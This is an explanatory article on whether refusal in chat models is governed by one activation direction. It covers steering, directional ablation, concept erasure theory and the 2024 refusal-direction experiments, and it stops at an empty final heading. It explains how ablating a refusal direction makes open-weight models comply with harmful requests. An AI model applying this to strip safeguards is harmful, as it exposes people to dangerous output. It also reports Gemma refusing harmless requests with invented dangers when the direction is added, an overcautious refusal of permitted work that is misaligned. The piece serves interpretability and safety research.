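# Is refusal in language models a single direction, and what remains when that direction is removed?

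## What it means for refusal to be a direction

A language model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked. Developers train chat models to refuse chiefly so that they turn down requests for dangerous or abusive material. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction in a model's internal activations controls refusal. Later researchers found more directions with a similar effect, and found that some refusals survive the removal of the first. Whether these results contradict each other depends on what a direction is, and on which of several different things a researcher counts when asking how many there are.

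In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals by their grounds, and these distinctions affect how to interpret nearly every experiment in this area. In a safety refusal, the model declines a request as harmful or against policy. In a non-safety refusal, the model declines a request because it is unclear, is impossible for the model, or treats the model as a person, for example by asking what it had for breakfast. In an over-refusal, the model declines a harmless request, often because its wording resembles that of a harmful one.

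### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. After training the model on a very large body of text, developers fine-tune it to follow instructions, using either examples of good replies or comparisons that rank one reply above another. Both kinds of data can include requests that the model should decline. When someone uses the finished model, software wraps the request in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Arditi and colleagues took their measurements at the markers after the request because, at that point, the model has processed everything the user wrote but has not started its reply.

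A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so explaining a refusal largely means finding what inside the model raised the probability of such an opening.

### The residual stream and directions in it

A transformer, the architecture behind most current chat models, holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, and every layer changes that vector by adding to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token. In each layer an attention block adds information drawn from other positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a computation on that position alone:

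new x = x + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its output back, and that output stays there until a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

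A direction is a natural thing to look for because a linear projection is a set of dot products. If r is a vector of length one, the dot product rᵀx (the sum of the products of matching entries in r and x) is the component of x along r. A later part of the network whose input weights line up with r responds to this number and is unaffected by anything in x perpendicular to r. Refusal would correspond to a direction if training led some middle layers to add a multiple of r when a request looks like one to decline, and led later layers to turn a large rᵀx into a high probability for "I'm sorry".

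If refusal is a direction, no single entry of the vector has to represent it. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. Individual neurons are also poor candidates, since many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why researchers moved from neurons to directions and other shapes in activation space.

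The idea that models store concepts as directions is still a hypothesis, though a productive one. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work by Engels and colleagues showing that some features of language models do not fit on a single line. A concept might occupy a curved surface or a region, and a search that can only return directions would still return a direction.

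### Finding a direction, adding it and removing it

The usual way to find a candidate direction is difference-in-means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, averages the vectors within each set, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. For example, if the residual stream had only two entries, and harmful prompts averaged (4, 3) and harmless ones (1, −1), the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8).

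Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations:

x' = x + a r

The number a sets the strength of the push, and a negative a pushes the other way. Ablation sets the component along r to zero:

x' = x − r rᵀx

If a prompt's activation is x = (5, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the component of x along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3r = (1.8, 2.4) from x leaves x' = (3.2, −2.4), whose component along r is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. Removing this one direction changes both entries of the vector, but the component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) stays at 4.

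Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between prompts along r, while ablation removes them. Ablation has to be repeated through the network because later layers can write the direction back in, so Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and token position. In most of this literature, a refusal direction is one that lowers refusal when removed and raises it when added.

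A refusal direction depends on which two sets of prompts researchers contrast to find it. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. If a model refuses nearly everything harmful and answers nearly everything else, the two contrasts use almost the same prompts. They differ when a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's safeguards) succeeds, or when the model refuses a harmless request. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes how Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for harmfulness, at the tokens of the request, and another for refusal, at the markers after it. In their experiments, a model could still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppressed the refusal. A direction obtained from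 harmful and harmless prompts may therefore represent some mixture of harmfulness and refusal, even if it is called a "refusal direction".

### Reading a concept and controlling a behaviour

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. The simplest kind computes wᵀx for some vector w and compares the result with a threshold, so w gives a direction in activation space. If a probe can separate refused prompts from answered ones on data it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information that predicts refusal, but the model may not use that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this gap to the method, because researchers train the probe after the model and on a different task, and the procedure doesn't test what the model does with the vector. The activation at the end of a harmful request also reflects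 the request's topic, phrasing and length, and a probe can score well by detecting any of these if they correlate with refusal in the data.

Belinkov describes experiments that tested whether models use the information that probes can read. Elazar and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech, projected out the directions the probes had found, and measured how well the model still predicted words. Removing a property that the probes could read very accurately did not necessarily affect the predictions much. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) had come to a more favourable view of probes. They used a probe's gradients to adjust a model's activations, and the model then did better on examples chosen to test agreement between subject and verb. Models therefore use some of the information that probes can read but not all of it, and a probe's accuracy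 does not show which information is used. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the same point about directions in current language models, some of which may be readable without having any causal connection to the output.

Even where a model uses a concept, the direction that detects it best need not be the direction that changes it best. Suppose the first entry of a vector carries the concept plus some noise, and the second entry carries only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so it points along (1, −1). Inputs with and without the concept differ on average only in the first entry, so the difference between their means points along (1, 0). Pushing the activation along (1, −1) changes the second entry as much as the first, even though the second doesn't carry the concept.

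Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for steering it. In three instruction-tuned models, they compared a continuous range of directions between a noise-adjusted detector and the plain difference in means, using strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best detector was not the best steering direction in any of the models. The best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best detector was, and a sweep over layers found the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They did not test refusal, but their result is a good reason to distrust claims about what controls refusal when the only evidence is a classifier.

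Unlike a probe, an intervention tests whether a direction affects a model's behaviour, because experimenters change the activation along that direction and observe the reply. A large enough change in almost any direction will disturb a model, so they compare the effect with that of random directions and check that replies to ordinary prompts stay the same. Even with these controls, an intervention shows only that the direction can change the behaviour. Barez and colleagues use refusal as an example, noting that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

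### Four things that "how many directions" can mean

One can count the directions along which a model's activations differ between refused and answered prompts. This requires no intervention, but the count depends heavily on how the researcher sorts the prompts. Difference-in-means on one pair of prompt sets always produces exactly one vector, so getting a single direction this way is no evidence that there is only one. Joad and colleagues used eleven sets of prompts, for different kinds of refusal, and got eleven directions. These were not near copies of each other, since the typical cosine similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Yet steering along any of the eleven raised refusal in much the same way, so a model can have many refusal directions by this count but a single control over how often it refuses.

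A second way to count includes every direction that is enough, on its own, to change the behaviour. This count is very large, because tilting a working direction slightly usually gives another working direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) made this more precise by searching for concept cones. A concept cone is the set of all non-negative combinations of several perpendicular basis directions, where every direction in the set controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Such a cone contains infinitely many sufficient directions, so its dimension is more informative than their number. Other behaviours can also have many sufficient directions. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* cites a finding by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner of more than 800 mutually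 perpendicular vectors that each steer a model towards writing code. Refusal can have many sufficient directions and still be very fragile, because if ablating any one of them ends refusal, an attacker needs only one.

An attacker or an auditor most wants to know the fewest directions that must be removed to end refusal. A list of directions that are each sufficient to produce refusal does not give this number, as two imaginary models show. The first refuses when its component along a or along b is large. Adding either direction produces refusal, but ablating a leaves every refusal that b triggers, so both must be removed. The second refuses only when both components are large. Ablating either one ends refusal, but adding just one to a harmless prompt may have no effect. The number also depends on which refusals the researcher tests and how few must remain before refusal counts as over. When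 Joad and colleagues ablated a direction taken from safety refusals, the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the unclear, impossible or humanising requests. Residual refusal is what remains after such an intervention, and a partial removal is an intervention that ends some kinds of refusal but not others. More removals may be needed than there were directions in the original contrast, because a backup route may stay inactive until the main one is removed.

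Finally, one can count mechanisms, meaning separate internal processes that each produce refusal. Perpendicular directions do not necessarily belong to separate mechanisms. Ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers can change it. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, ablated each in turn, and saw the other weaken in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. This test measures how two directions affect each other, but it does not trace the whole process that produces a refusal. There can also be more or fewer mechanisms than removals. If two processes both write their results along r, ablating r removes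 both results. A single process can also leave traces along several perpendicular directions as it passes from layer to layer.

Arditi and colleagues called their direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that ablating it stopped models from refusing harmful requests and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These tests do not imply that there is only one such direction, although the phrase suggests this in ordinary speech. For example, a component along direction *a* in an early layer could cause a component along direction *b* in a later layer, which in turn causes the refusal. Removing either component would then stop the refusal, and adding either would produce it. Both directions would be necessary and sufficient in the experimental sense, although there are two of them and arguably one mechanism. So the existence of further directions that pass both tests does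 not by itself refute the 2024 result. A refusal that persists after the ablation does limit the result, at least for requests of that kind.

### Why the count matters

Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models, and anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter its activations. Arditi and colleagues interpreted their result as showing that these models' safety training is brittle, and offered it as evidence in the debate about when releasing them is responsible. A finding that refusal involves "multiple directions" could be good or bad news for the safety of open-weight models, depending on what the experiment showed. If many directions must be removed to end refusal, the safeguard is harder to remove. If removing any one of many directions is enough, an attacker has more ways to end refusal, and making the model robust to the loss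 of one direction blocks only one of them.

Needing many removals to stop a model from refusing doesn't guarantee much protection either. Joad and colleagues also built a single direction from a mixture of all eleven sets of prompts, and ablating it suppressed most refusals across the different kinds. Someone who knows the different kinds of refusal in a model can apparently target what they have in common.

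The number of directions also matters for interpretability research, because refusal is one of the field's best-known successes and people cite it as a case where researchers found the internal cause of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness among the main limitations of such explanations, since an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. A safeguard built on an incomplete explanation can fail as a result. A monitor that checks one direction for signs of a harmful request will miss any request that the model handles along another. An auditor who ablates one direction and sees the model comply with harmful prompts may report that it no longer refuses, when it would still decline a large share of requests of other kinds.

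## What the mathematics of erasing a direction guarantees

Ablating the difference-in-means direction between refused and answered prompts makes the two sets' average activations equal at the layer where the researcher measured them. This follows from simple algebra and would happen with any model and any two sets of prompts. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) works out what equal averages imply for linear classifiers. Its theorem limits how many directions need to be erased to defeat such a classifier, but implies much less about what the model will do afterwards.

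### Equal means and linear classifiers

The theorem concerns inputs sorted into k classes. A linear predictor computes one score per class from the activation x, as b + Wx, and a loss function measures how far those scores are from the correct label. A constant predictor gives every input the same scores. Belrose and colleagues proved that the best constant predictor does as well as any linear one exactly when all k classes have the same mean activation. They call such data linearly guarded. The result holds for convex losses, for which the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, is convex.

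If the class means are all equal, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant one. Because the loss is convex, replacing every activation with the mean of its class cannot raise a linear predictor's average loss. With equal means, this replacement gives every input the same scores, so the original predictor did no better than a constant. Conversely, at the best constant predictor under cross-entropy, where W is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is zero only if the class means are equal. If they differ, some small change to W therefore lowers the loss.

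The limit on the number of directions comes from the way averages work. Let μ be the overall mean, μᵢ the mean of class i, and pᵢ the share of inputs in that class. Then

p₁(μ₁ − μ) + p₂(μ₂ − μ) + … + pₖ(μₖ − μ) = 0

Any k − 1 of these differences determine the remaining one, so together they span at most k − 1 dimensions. A linear edit makes the class means equal if and only if it removes this whole span. That means removing at most one direction for two classes and at most two for three. The number can be smaller than k − 1, for example when three class means lie on one line.

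Many edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the subspace spanned by the differences between class means, and undoes the rescaling. Ordinary ablation of the difference in means also makes the means of two classes equal, but it usually changes the activations more than LEACE does.

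The two-class case matters most for research on refusal. A researcher might label prompts "refused" and "answered", ablate the difference in means, and find that a linear probe can no longer separate them. The same thing would happen if the labels were "mentions a river" and "does not mention a river", so the result is not evidence that the model represents refusal along one direction.

Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A linear rule can sometimes classify well even when the class means are equal. Suppose that, along some line, every answered prompt sits at 0, three quarters of the refused prompts sit at −1, and the remaining quarter sit at 3. Both means are 0, yet a threshold at −0.5 labels 87.5 per cent of the prompts correctly if the two sets are equally large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point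 about AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other.

The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows the true means, but in practice they are estimated from a sample. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, simulated activations with 1,024 entries, where the sign of one entry determined the label. They estimated the difference in means from 100 examples, erased it, and trained a new classifier on fresh data. The classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. When they used 8,000 examples for the estimate, the AUROC fell to 0.57. A probe that still works after an ablation is therefore not enough to show that a second direction exists, because the probe may be picking up an error in the estimate of the first.

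### Non-linear readers and later layers

Classes with equal means can still differ in spread, in shape, and in how the entries of the vector vary together, and a non-linear classifier can use any of these differences. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) removed gender information from word embeddings until a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0 per cent of the time. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment using differences between class means, and a non-linear classifier was still 81.6 per cent accurate. The layers of a transformer are also non-linear, so information that a linear probe cannot find may still be available to the model.

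Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) try to close this gap in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Their method is designed to guard against non-linear classifiers as well, and they measure how much useful information it destroys. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no efficient method can guard against non-linear classifiers in general without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

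Linear guarding can also hold for a dataset as a whole but fail within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies in which gender is guarded overall but recoverable among the nurses. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fitted separate probes within each class of the main task and found that low leakage overall did not generally mean low leakage within the classes. Similarly, a probe for refusal might fail on a mixed set of prompts but succeed on the medical questions among them.

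The guarantee also covers only the activations that the researcher edited. If the researcher edits only one token position, attention can bring the information back from another. Editing one layer also changes the distribution of activations at every later layer, so Belrose and colleagues warn that erasers fitted separately to each layer of the original model may fail when applied together. They instead fitted the erasers one layer at a time, each on activations that the earlier erasers had already changed. Arditi and colleagues used a different procedure, ablating a single refusal direction at every layer. This keeps the component along that direction at zero throughout the network, but refused and answered prompts may differ along some other direction in a later layer.

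The guarantee also doesn't determine how much the model's behaviour changes. Belrose and colleagues used their layer-by-layer procedure to erase parts of speech from LLaMA 7B, an open-weight language model. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder method with the same linear guarantee raised the error to 3.24. They attribute the difference to collateral damage, and say that with the cruder method alone they would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

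### An example with two kinds of refusal

An imaginary model whose activations have two entries shows how these facts apply to refusal. Benign prompts sit at (0, 0), prompts the model refuses on safety grounds at (4, 0), and prompts it refuses because they are beyond its capabilities at (1, 3). For simplicity, every prompt sits exactly at its group's mean. The model refuses whenever an activation is more than 2.5 from the benign mean. Before any intervention, the safety group is at distance 4 and the capability group at √10, or about 3.16, so the model refuses both.

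A researcher who contrasts only safety refusals with benign prompts finds the direction (1, 0). Ablating it moves the safety group to (0, 0), and the model answers those prompts. The capability group moves to (0, 3), which is still 3 away from the benign mean, so the model keeps refusing those prompts and the removal is only partial.

Another researcher pools the two kinds of refusal in equal numbers. The mean of the pooled set is (2.5, 1.5), so the difference from the benign mean points along (2.5, 1.5). Ablating this direction leaves the safety group at about (1.06, −1.76) and the capability group at about (−1.06, 1.76). Both groups are now 2.06 from the benign mean, which is within the threshold, so the model answers everything. The table shows each group's distance from the benign mean and includes a case with three safety refusals for every capability refusal in the pooled set.

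| Group | No ablation | (1, 0) ablated | Pooled difference ablated, equal mix | Pooled difference ablated, 3:1 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 (answered) | 0 (answered) | 0 (answered) | 0 (answered) |
| Safety | 4.00 (refused) | 0 (answered) | 2.06 (answered) | 0.90 (answered) |
| Capability | 3.16 (refused) | 3.00 (refused) | 2.06 (answered) | 2.70 (refused) |

After the equal-mix ablation, the model no longer refuses any prompts, but the three groups still lie at different points on a line, with benign prompts between safety and capability prompts. A linear classifier can still separate safety prompts from capability prompts perfectly. To make all three means equal, the researcher would have to remove a second direction, which is within the k − 1 bound of two directions for three classes. A behaviour can disappear before the representation behind it does, so an auditor who sees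 this model comply with everything cannot conclude that it has lost the distinction between the groups. If further training lowered the threshold from 2.5 to 2, the model would again refuse both safety and capability prompts.

In the same example with the threshold at 2, the equal-mix ablation gives refused and answered prompts the same mean, so the data are linearly guarded for these two labels. Yet the model still refuses the same prompts as before, because its rule depends on distance, which is non-linear.

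In the 3:1 case, the model and the kinds of refusal are the same, but the pooled direction now points closer to the safety group, and ablating it leaves the model still refusing the capability group. The number of refusals that remain after ablating a pooled direction can therefore depend on the ratio in which the researcher happened to mix the prompts.

### Counting directions by repeated erasure

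One way to try to count the directions a model uses for a concept is to remove them until none are left. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a method that takes this approach, called iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to predict the concept, project out the direction it found, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common class. Using this method, they reported that gender in word embeddings spans "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions.

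Linear guarding requires far smaller numbers than these. Haghighatkhah and colleagues linearly guarded gender with a single projection along the difference in means, where iterative erasure needed 10 to 15 projections. Belrose and colleagues compared the methods on 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, which is k − 1. Iterative erasure removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing.

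The count is so high because a trained classifier usually doesn't point along the difference in means. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain this for support vector machines, the classifiers used in the original method. A support vector machine finds the widest gap between two classes, so the points near the gap determine its direction and points further inside have little influence. Projecting out that direction closes the gap, but the means still differ, and the next classifier finds another direction that separates the classes.

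Jin and colleagues proved that the count can change even when the activations carry the same information. In their construction, a concept depends on one number S, and a second number N is unrelated noise. If the activation is (S, N), the best least-squares probe points along (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves only noise, so the count is one. Now let the activation be (S + N, N), which contains the same information. The best probe now points along (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the noise, as in the earlier detector example. Removing this direction leaves S + 2N, which still correlates with the concept, so a second probe succeeds and the count is two. Removing (1, 0) alone would have been enough.

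The discrepancy can be much larger. Jin and colleagues simulated eight-entry activations with a target that depended on two dimensions. Iterative erasure gave a count of two in the original coordinates and eight in every stretched version they tried. Rotating the activations without stretching them does not change the count. But training does not ensure that a concept and the noise around it are perpendicular, so the count depends on the procedure as well as the concept.

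It can also overstate what the model uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative erasure on BERT in the word-prediction tests that Belinkov describes. The procedure removed 36 directions for the label "starts a phrase" and 22 for "ends a phrase". Word-prediction accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0 per cent to 94.2 and 94.3 respectively. In a second version, where BERT had to guess hidden words, accuracy fell by only 0.8 and 1.5 points. Dozens of directions carried information about phrase boundaries, but the model seems to have made almost no use of them at that stage.

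When removing many directions changes a model's behaviour, the number of removals alone may be the cause. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for labels of grammatical relations between words. Iterative erasure made 779 projections, and BERT's accuracy dropped from 94.1 to 8.7 per cent. The same number of random projections lowered it to 4.7 per cent. BERT's vectors have only 768 entries, so 779 random projections erase practically everything, and the drop cannot be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. With one projection for each of the 41 classes, accuracy fell to 79.5 per cent, while 41 random projections left it at 94.0, so this smaller drop could be attributed to the loss of grammatical information.

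A researcher studying refusal can run the same loop but keep ablating directions until the model no longer refuses. The number of directions removed is closer to what an auditor wants, because it measures behaviour. It still depends on how the researcher chooses each direction, and it needs the same comparison with random removals.

### Features that do not fit in one dimension

None of these counts settles whether a concept is multi-dimensional in itself or is a bundle of one-dimensional concepts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that separates the two cases. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input in some set, namely the inputs on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, one can split its vector into two parts a and b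 that meet at least one of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example for the names of places.
- The distribution is a mixture of two cases that never overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. A feature for breeds of dog, with a separate axis for each breed, would fit this description.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift produces such a split. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also defined scores that measure how close a feature comes to each.

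Their clearest examples are days of the week and months of the year, which the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange in order around a circle. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. If one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. The authors intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that these models use them for calculations such as counting forward from a given day. Erasing the seven days could take up to six directions under the k − 1 bound, but two are enough if the days' means lie on a circle, because a circle lies in a plane.

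By this definition, the imaginary model's refusals are not an irreducible feature, even though making the three group means equal requires erasing two directions. The three groups are the corners of a triangle, which counts as a mixture under the second condition. A concept cone of several dimensions, such as those Wollschläger and colleagues found, does not show irreducibility either, because it describes which interventions change the model's replies, while the definition depends on how activations are distributed across prompts. Statistical independence also differs from representational independence, which concerns how ablating one direction affects another in later layers. To show that refusal is irreducible, a researcher would need to find refused prompts whose activations vary together along several directions, in a pattern that no rotation separates into independent parts or distinct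 kinds of refusal.

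## Experiments that remove or add one direction

Equal averages guarantee little about behaviour, so the case for a refusal direction depends on experiments that change a model's activations and then examine its replies. Arditi and colleagues ran the first large set of such experiments on refusal, using 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Most later studies repeat their design or vary one part of it.

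### The 2024 experiments

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the online post that previewed the paper, describes how the group first searched for the individual neurons and attention heads that produce refusal. The search gave a rough outline of a circuit but little insight. The group then asked whether harmful requests of many kinds all pass through one intermediate feature before the model refuses. If so, erasing that feature should block refusal, and adding it should cause refusal.

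For each model, the researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts and took the difference in mean activations between the two sets at many points in the network. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they used separate validation prompts to choose one. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), which copies the procedure, describes the rule as choosing the candidate whose ablation leaves the fewest refusals of harmful prompts, provided that adding it can induce refusal and that ablating it hardly changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts.

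"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested ablation on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with ten categories that include fraud, malware and disinformation. Each reply got two scores. The refusal score came from a crude search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The safety score came from Llama Guard 2, a classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe. Both scores are useful because a model can stop apologising and still write nothing harmful. Across the models, ablation lowered the refusal rate and produced more unsafe replies.

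In the opposite test, the researchers added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless prompts, and the models began to refuse them. According to the preview post, the amount added matched the direction's average strength on harmful prompts. This makes the result more convincing, because ordinary harmful requests produce that level of the signal.

The addition result did not much surprise the group. Their post cites Zou and colleagues (2023), who added a harmfulness direction to the model Vicuna 13B and saw refusals of harmless prompts rise by 8 percentage points. The ablation result was more novel. According to the post, Rimsky and colleagues (2023) had found a refusal direction that changed a model's answers to multiple-choice questions but did not stop it from refusing in free text.

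### What the two tests establish

"Necessary" and "sufficient" have narrow meanings in these experiments. A direction r is necessary if the model rarely refuses harmful test prompts when rᵀx is held at zero, and sufficient if the model often refuses harmless ones when r is added at the strength typical of harmful prompts. Both findings are specific to the model, prompts and context tested. They come from comparing the model's behavior with and without r, not from comparing r with other directions.

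In an online exchange, Arditi explained that the group removed the direction r everywhere because, if the model cannot represent r at any point, any change in its behaviour must be due to the loss of r. He added that removing r in one local region could work just as well, which suggests that some part of the network uses it there. This argument attributes the change to r as a whole. If r also carries information about topic or tone, the ablation removes that too.

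How the researchers chose the direction affects how much the second finding adds to the first. In the preview post, they selected it only because removing it prevented refusal. Adding it also caused refusal, which the selection method did not guarantee. The later selection rule rejects any candidate that cannot induce refusal, so some ability to cause refusal is built in, and the experiment tests how large the effect is on new prompts.

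A drop in refusal is also hard to interpret without knowing what ablating other directions would do. In *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, Leung (2026) reproduced the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, and repeated every test with a random direction. Before running anything, he set how large an effect would count as a success.

| Share of prompts refused by Qwen2.5-1.5B | No intervention | Fitted direction | Random direction |
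|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, direction ablated | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmless prompts, direction added | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

A second run with freshly sampled prompts gave much the same pattern, with refusal of harmful prompts falling to 0.12.

The random direction is a fair control for addition, since Leung gave both vectors the same length, but it is a weak control for ablation. In a residual stream with 1,500 entries, a random direction accounts on average for 1/1,500 of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. The difference in means accounts for far more, because it separates two very different sets of prompts. A stronger control would ablate the difference in means between two harmless topics, such as cooking and car repair. If the model still refused after that, it would rule out the explanation that removing any prominent direction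 stops a model from refusing.

### The system prompt and TruthfulQA

Two results in the 2024 paper complicate its main claim. The first is that a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, can sharply reduce how often an ablated model complies with harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues tested ablated models with and without their system prompts on HarmBench, a benchmark for comparing attacks on safety training. Ablated Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9 per cent of the harmful requests without a system prompt but only 22.6 per cent with one. Qwen 7B hardly changed, at 74.8 per cent without and 79.2 per cent with.

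Llama-2's default system prompt calls for safety refusals and one kind of non-safety refusal. It instructs the model not to include harmful, unethical or illegal content in its answers. The full text, reproduced in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), also instructs the model to explain why a question makes no sense instead of giving a wrong answer.

The Llama-2 figures show that refusal does not depend on r alone. Ablation holds rᵀx at zero with or without a system prompt, so the prompt must have lowered compliance by 57 points through some other part of the activations. This fits an earlier finding described in the preview post. Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported that system prompts hardly change how well harmful and harmless requests separate, and instead shift activations along a different direction that affects refusal more directly.

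It is less clear whether this other route counts as a second refusal mechanism. A model can follow an instruction to avoid harmful content in the same way as it follows an instruction to answer in French. On that reading, the ablation disabled the refusal learned in training, and the model then refused because of the instruction in the system prompt. The distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to know whether the model will still refuse. Qwen 7B may behave differently because its system prompt is less demanding, because it follows the prompt less closely, or for some other reason.

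The second complication is that ablation lowered the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, although they scored about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Some TruthfulQA questions deal with conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a good answer pushes back against the premise. Pushing back is similar to refusing, so the direction may support both. It may also carry something broader, such as a general wariness towards dubious requests. In either case, the selection rule's check for side effects would probably miss the problem, because it uses only everyday, harmless prompts.

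### From a sufficient direction to the only one

The experiments show that each of the 13 models has a direction with these two effects. Arditi and colleagues call the work an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to extract the direction. An existence proof doesn't rule out other directions with the same effects, and Wollschläger and colleagues later found whole cones of them.

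The preview post also plots the activations using principal component analysis, whose first component is the direction along which the points vary most. Harmful and harmless prompts separated along this component alone, and after a certain layer it was identical to the difference in means. The post presents this as strong evidence that refusal occupies a one-dimensional subspace.

A short calculation shows why the plot is weaker evidence than it looks. For two equally large sets of prompts whose means differ by the vector δ,

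total covariance = average covariance within the sets + ¼ δδᵀ

The second term adds variance only along δ. If the two sets are far apart compared with the spread within each, this term dominates and the first principal component points almost exactly along δ. This would happen with any two sets of very different prompts, such as recipes and tax questions. The plot therefore shows that the harmful and harmless prompts were far apart, but a second kind of refusal would not appear in it if the prompts did not include that kind.

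The experiments mostly tested safety refusals. According to the post, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and a 2023 competition set, all of which collect requests for dangerous or abusive material. The ten categories of JailbreakBench cover different subjects, but a refusal in any of them is still a safety refusal. The experiments therefore could not show whether refusals on other grounds depend on the same direction, and many of those refusals survive its removal.

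The researchers' post says that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no human interpretation, and that they call it a refusal direction for convenience. Their examples of induced refusals suggest that it represents harm. When they added the direction and asked Gemma 7B for five books on machine learning, it declined, saying that a list would be unethical and potentially harmful. When they asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification was addictive and unsuitable for schools. These examples are hand-picked, but a pure signal to decline would not obviously lead a model to invent a danger. The model seems more likely to have mistaken harmless requests for harmful ones.

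### The choice of comparison prompts

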